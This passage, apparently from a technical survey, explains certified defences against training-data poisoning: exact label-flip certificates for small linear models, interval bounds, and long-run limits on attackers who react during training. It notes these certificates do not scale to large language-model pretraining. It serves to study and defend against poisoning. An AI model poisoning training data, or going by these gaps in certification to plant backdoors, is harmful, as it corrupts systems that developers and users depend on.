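The attacked models were all linear and were trained on 80, 100 or 320 examples. On the 100-example dataset, the solver proved within an hour which set of up to five label flips was worst. There are about 75 million ways to choose five labels out of 100. With six or more flips, the solver ran out of time but still gave a valid limit on the damage. The interval methods could not guarantee any accuracy above 0% in these experiments, partly because each poisoned example has a larger effect in such small datasets.

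Replacing the test error with the squared distance to w* in the same program would give the closest that any permitted dataset can bring training to the chosen weights. Sosnin and colleagues didn't try this, and it would be practical only for very small models.

Both the interval method and the exact method cover only one starting point and one batch order. This seriously limits general claims about a training recipe, but matters less to a developer who wants to check a finished run and knows its seed. Even if the developer has only the poisoned data, they can use a certificate that covers changes in both directions. If at most n examples differ from the clean set, the clean set is within n changes of the poisoned data, so a certified prediction is the one that clean training would have produced.

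### Attackers who react during training

*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) considers a learner that receives one example at a time, such as a system that keeps learning from user feedback. Each example has a fixed probability of being poisoned, and the attacker sees the current weights before choosing a poisoned one. The method limits the attacker's average gain over a long run instead of bounding the weights.

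To get the limit, choose any function V of the weights and find the largest possible value, B, of

(attacker's gain at w) + (expected V after the next update) − V(w),

over all weights w and all permitted poisoned points. The gain at each step is then at most B plus the expected fall in V. Over a long run these falls largely cancel, so the average gain is at most B.

For example, suppose a learner updates its estimate w to 0.9w + 0.1z for each new point z. Clean points are all 0, a tenth of the points are poisoned, and the attacker can choose values between −11 and 11. If the attacker's gain is w², using V = 8.2w² gives an upper limit of about 2.17 on the average gain. An attacker who always submits 11 gets an average gain of 1.78, so reacting to the learner can increase the gain by at most about 22%.

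Bose and colleagues calculated such limits for estimating a mean in 20 dimensions and for linear classifiers on pairs of image classes, with 1% to 5% of the data poisoned. They also tested a linear model that scores chatbot answers using features from a pretrained language model. They left deep networks to future work.

| Method | What it bounds | Tested on | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | Every weight at the end of training | Small networks and the last layers of larger ones | Known start and batch order; at most n poisoned examples per batch; limited changes or clipped gradients |
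| Exact mixed-integer program | The worst result of any permitted poisoning | Linear models with 80 to 320 training examples | Known start and batch order; at most n poisoned examples in total; inputs within a fixed range |
| Limit for reacting attackers | The attacker's long-run average gain | Means, linear classifiers and a linear scoring model | Fixed chance that each example is poisoned; known distribution of clean data |

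No test in the table used a model nearly as large as those in the 250-document experiments. A certificate against that attack would have to bound the values of hundreds of millions of weights throughout a full pretraining run, and interval bounds tend to loosen exponentially as networks get deeper.
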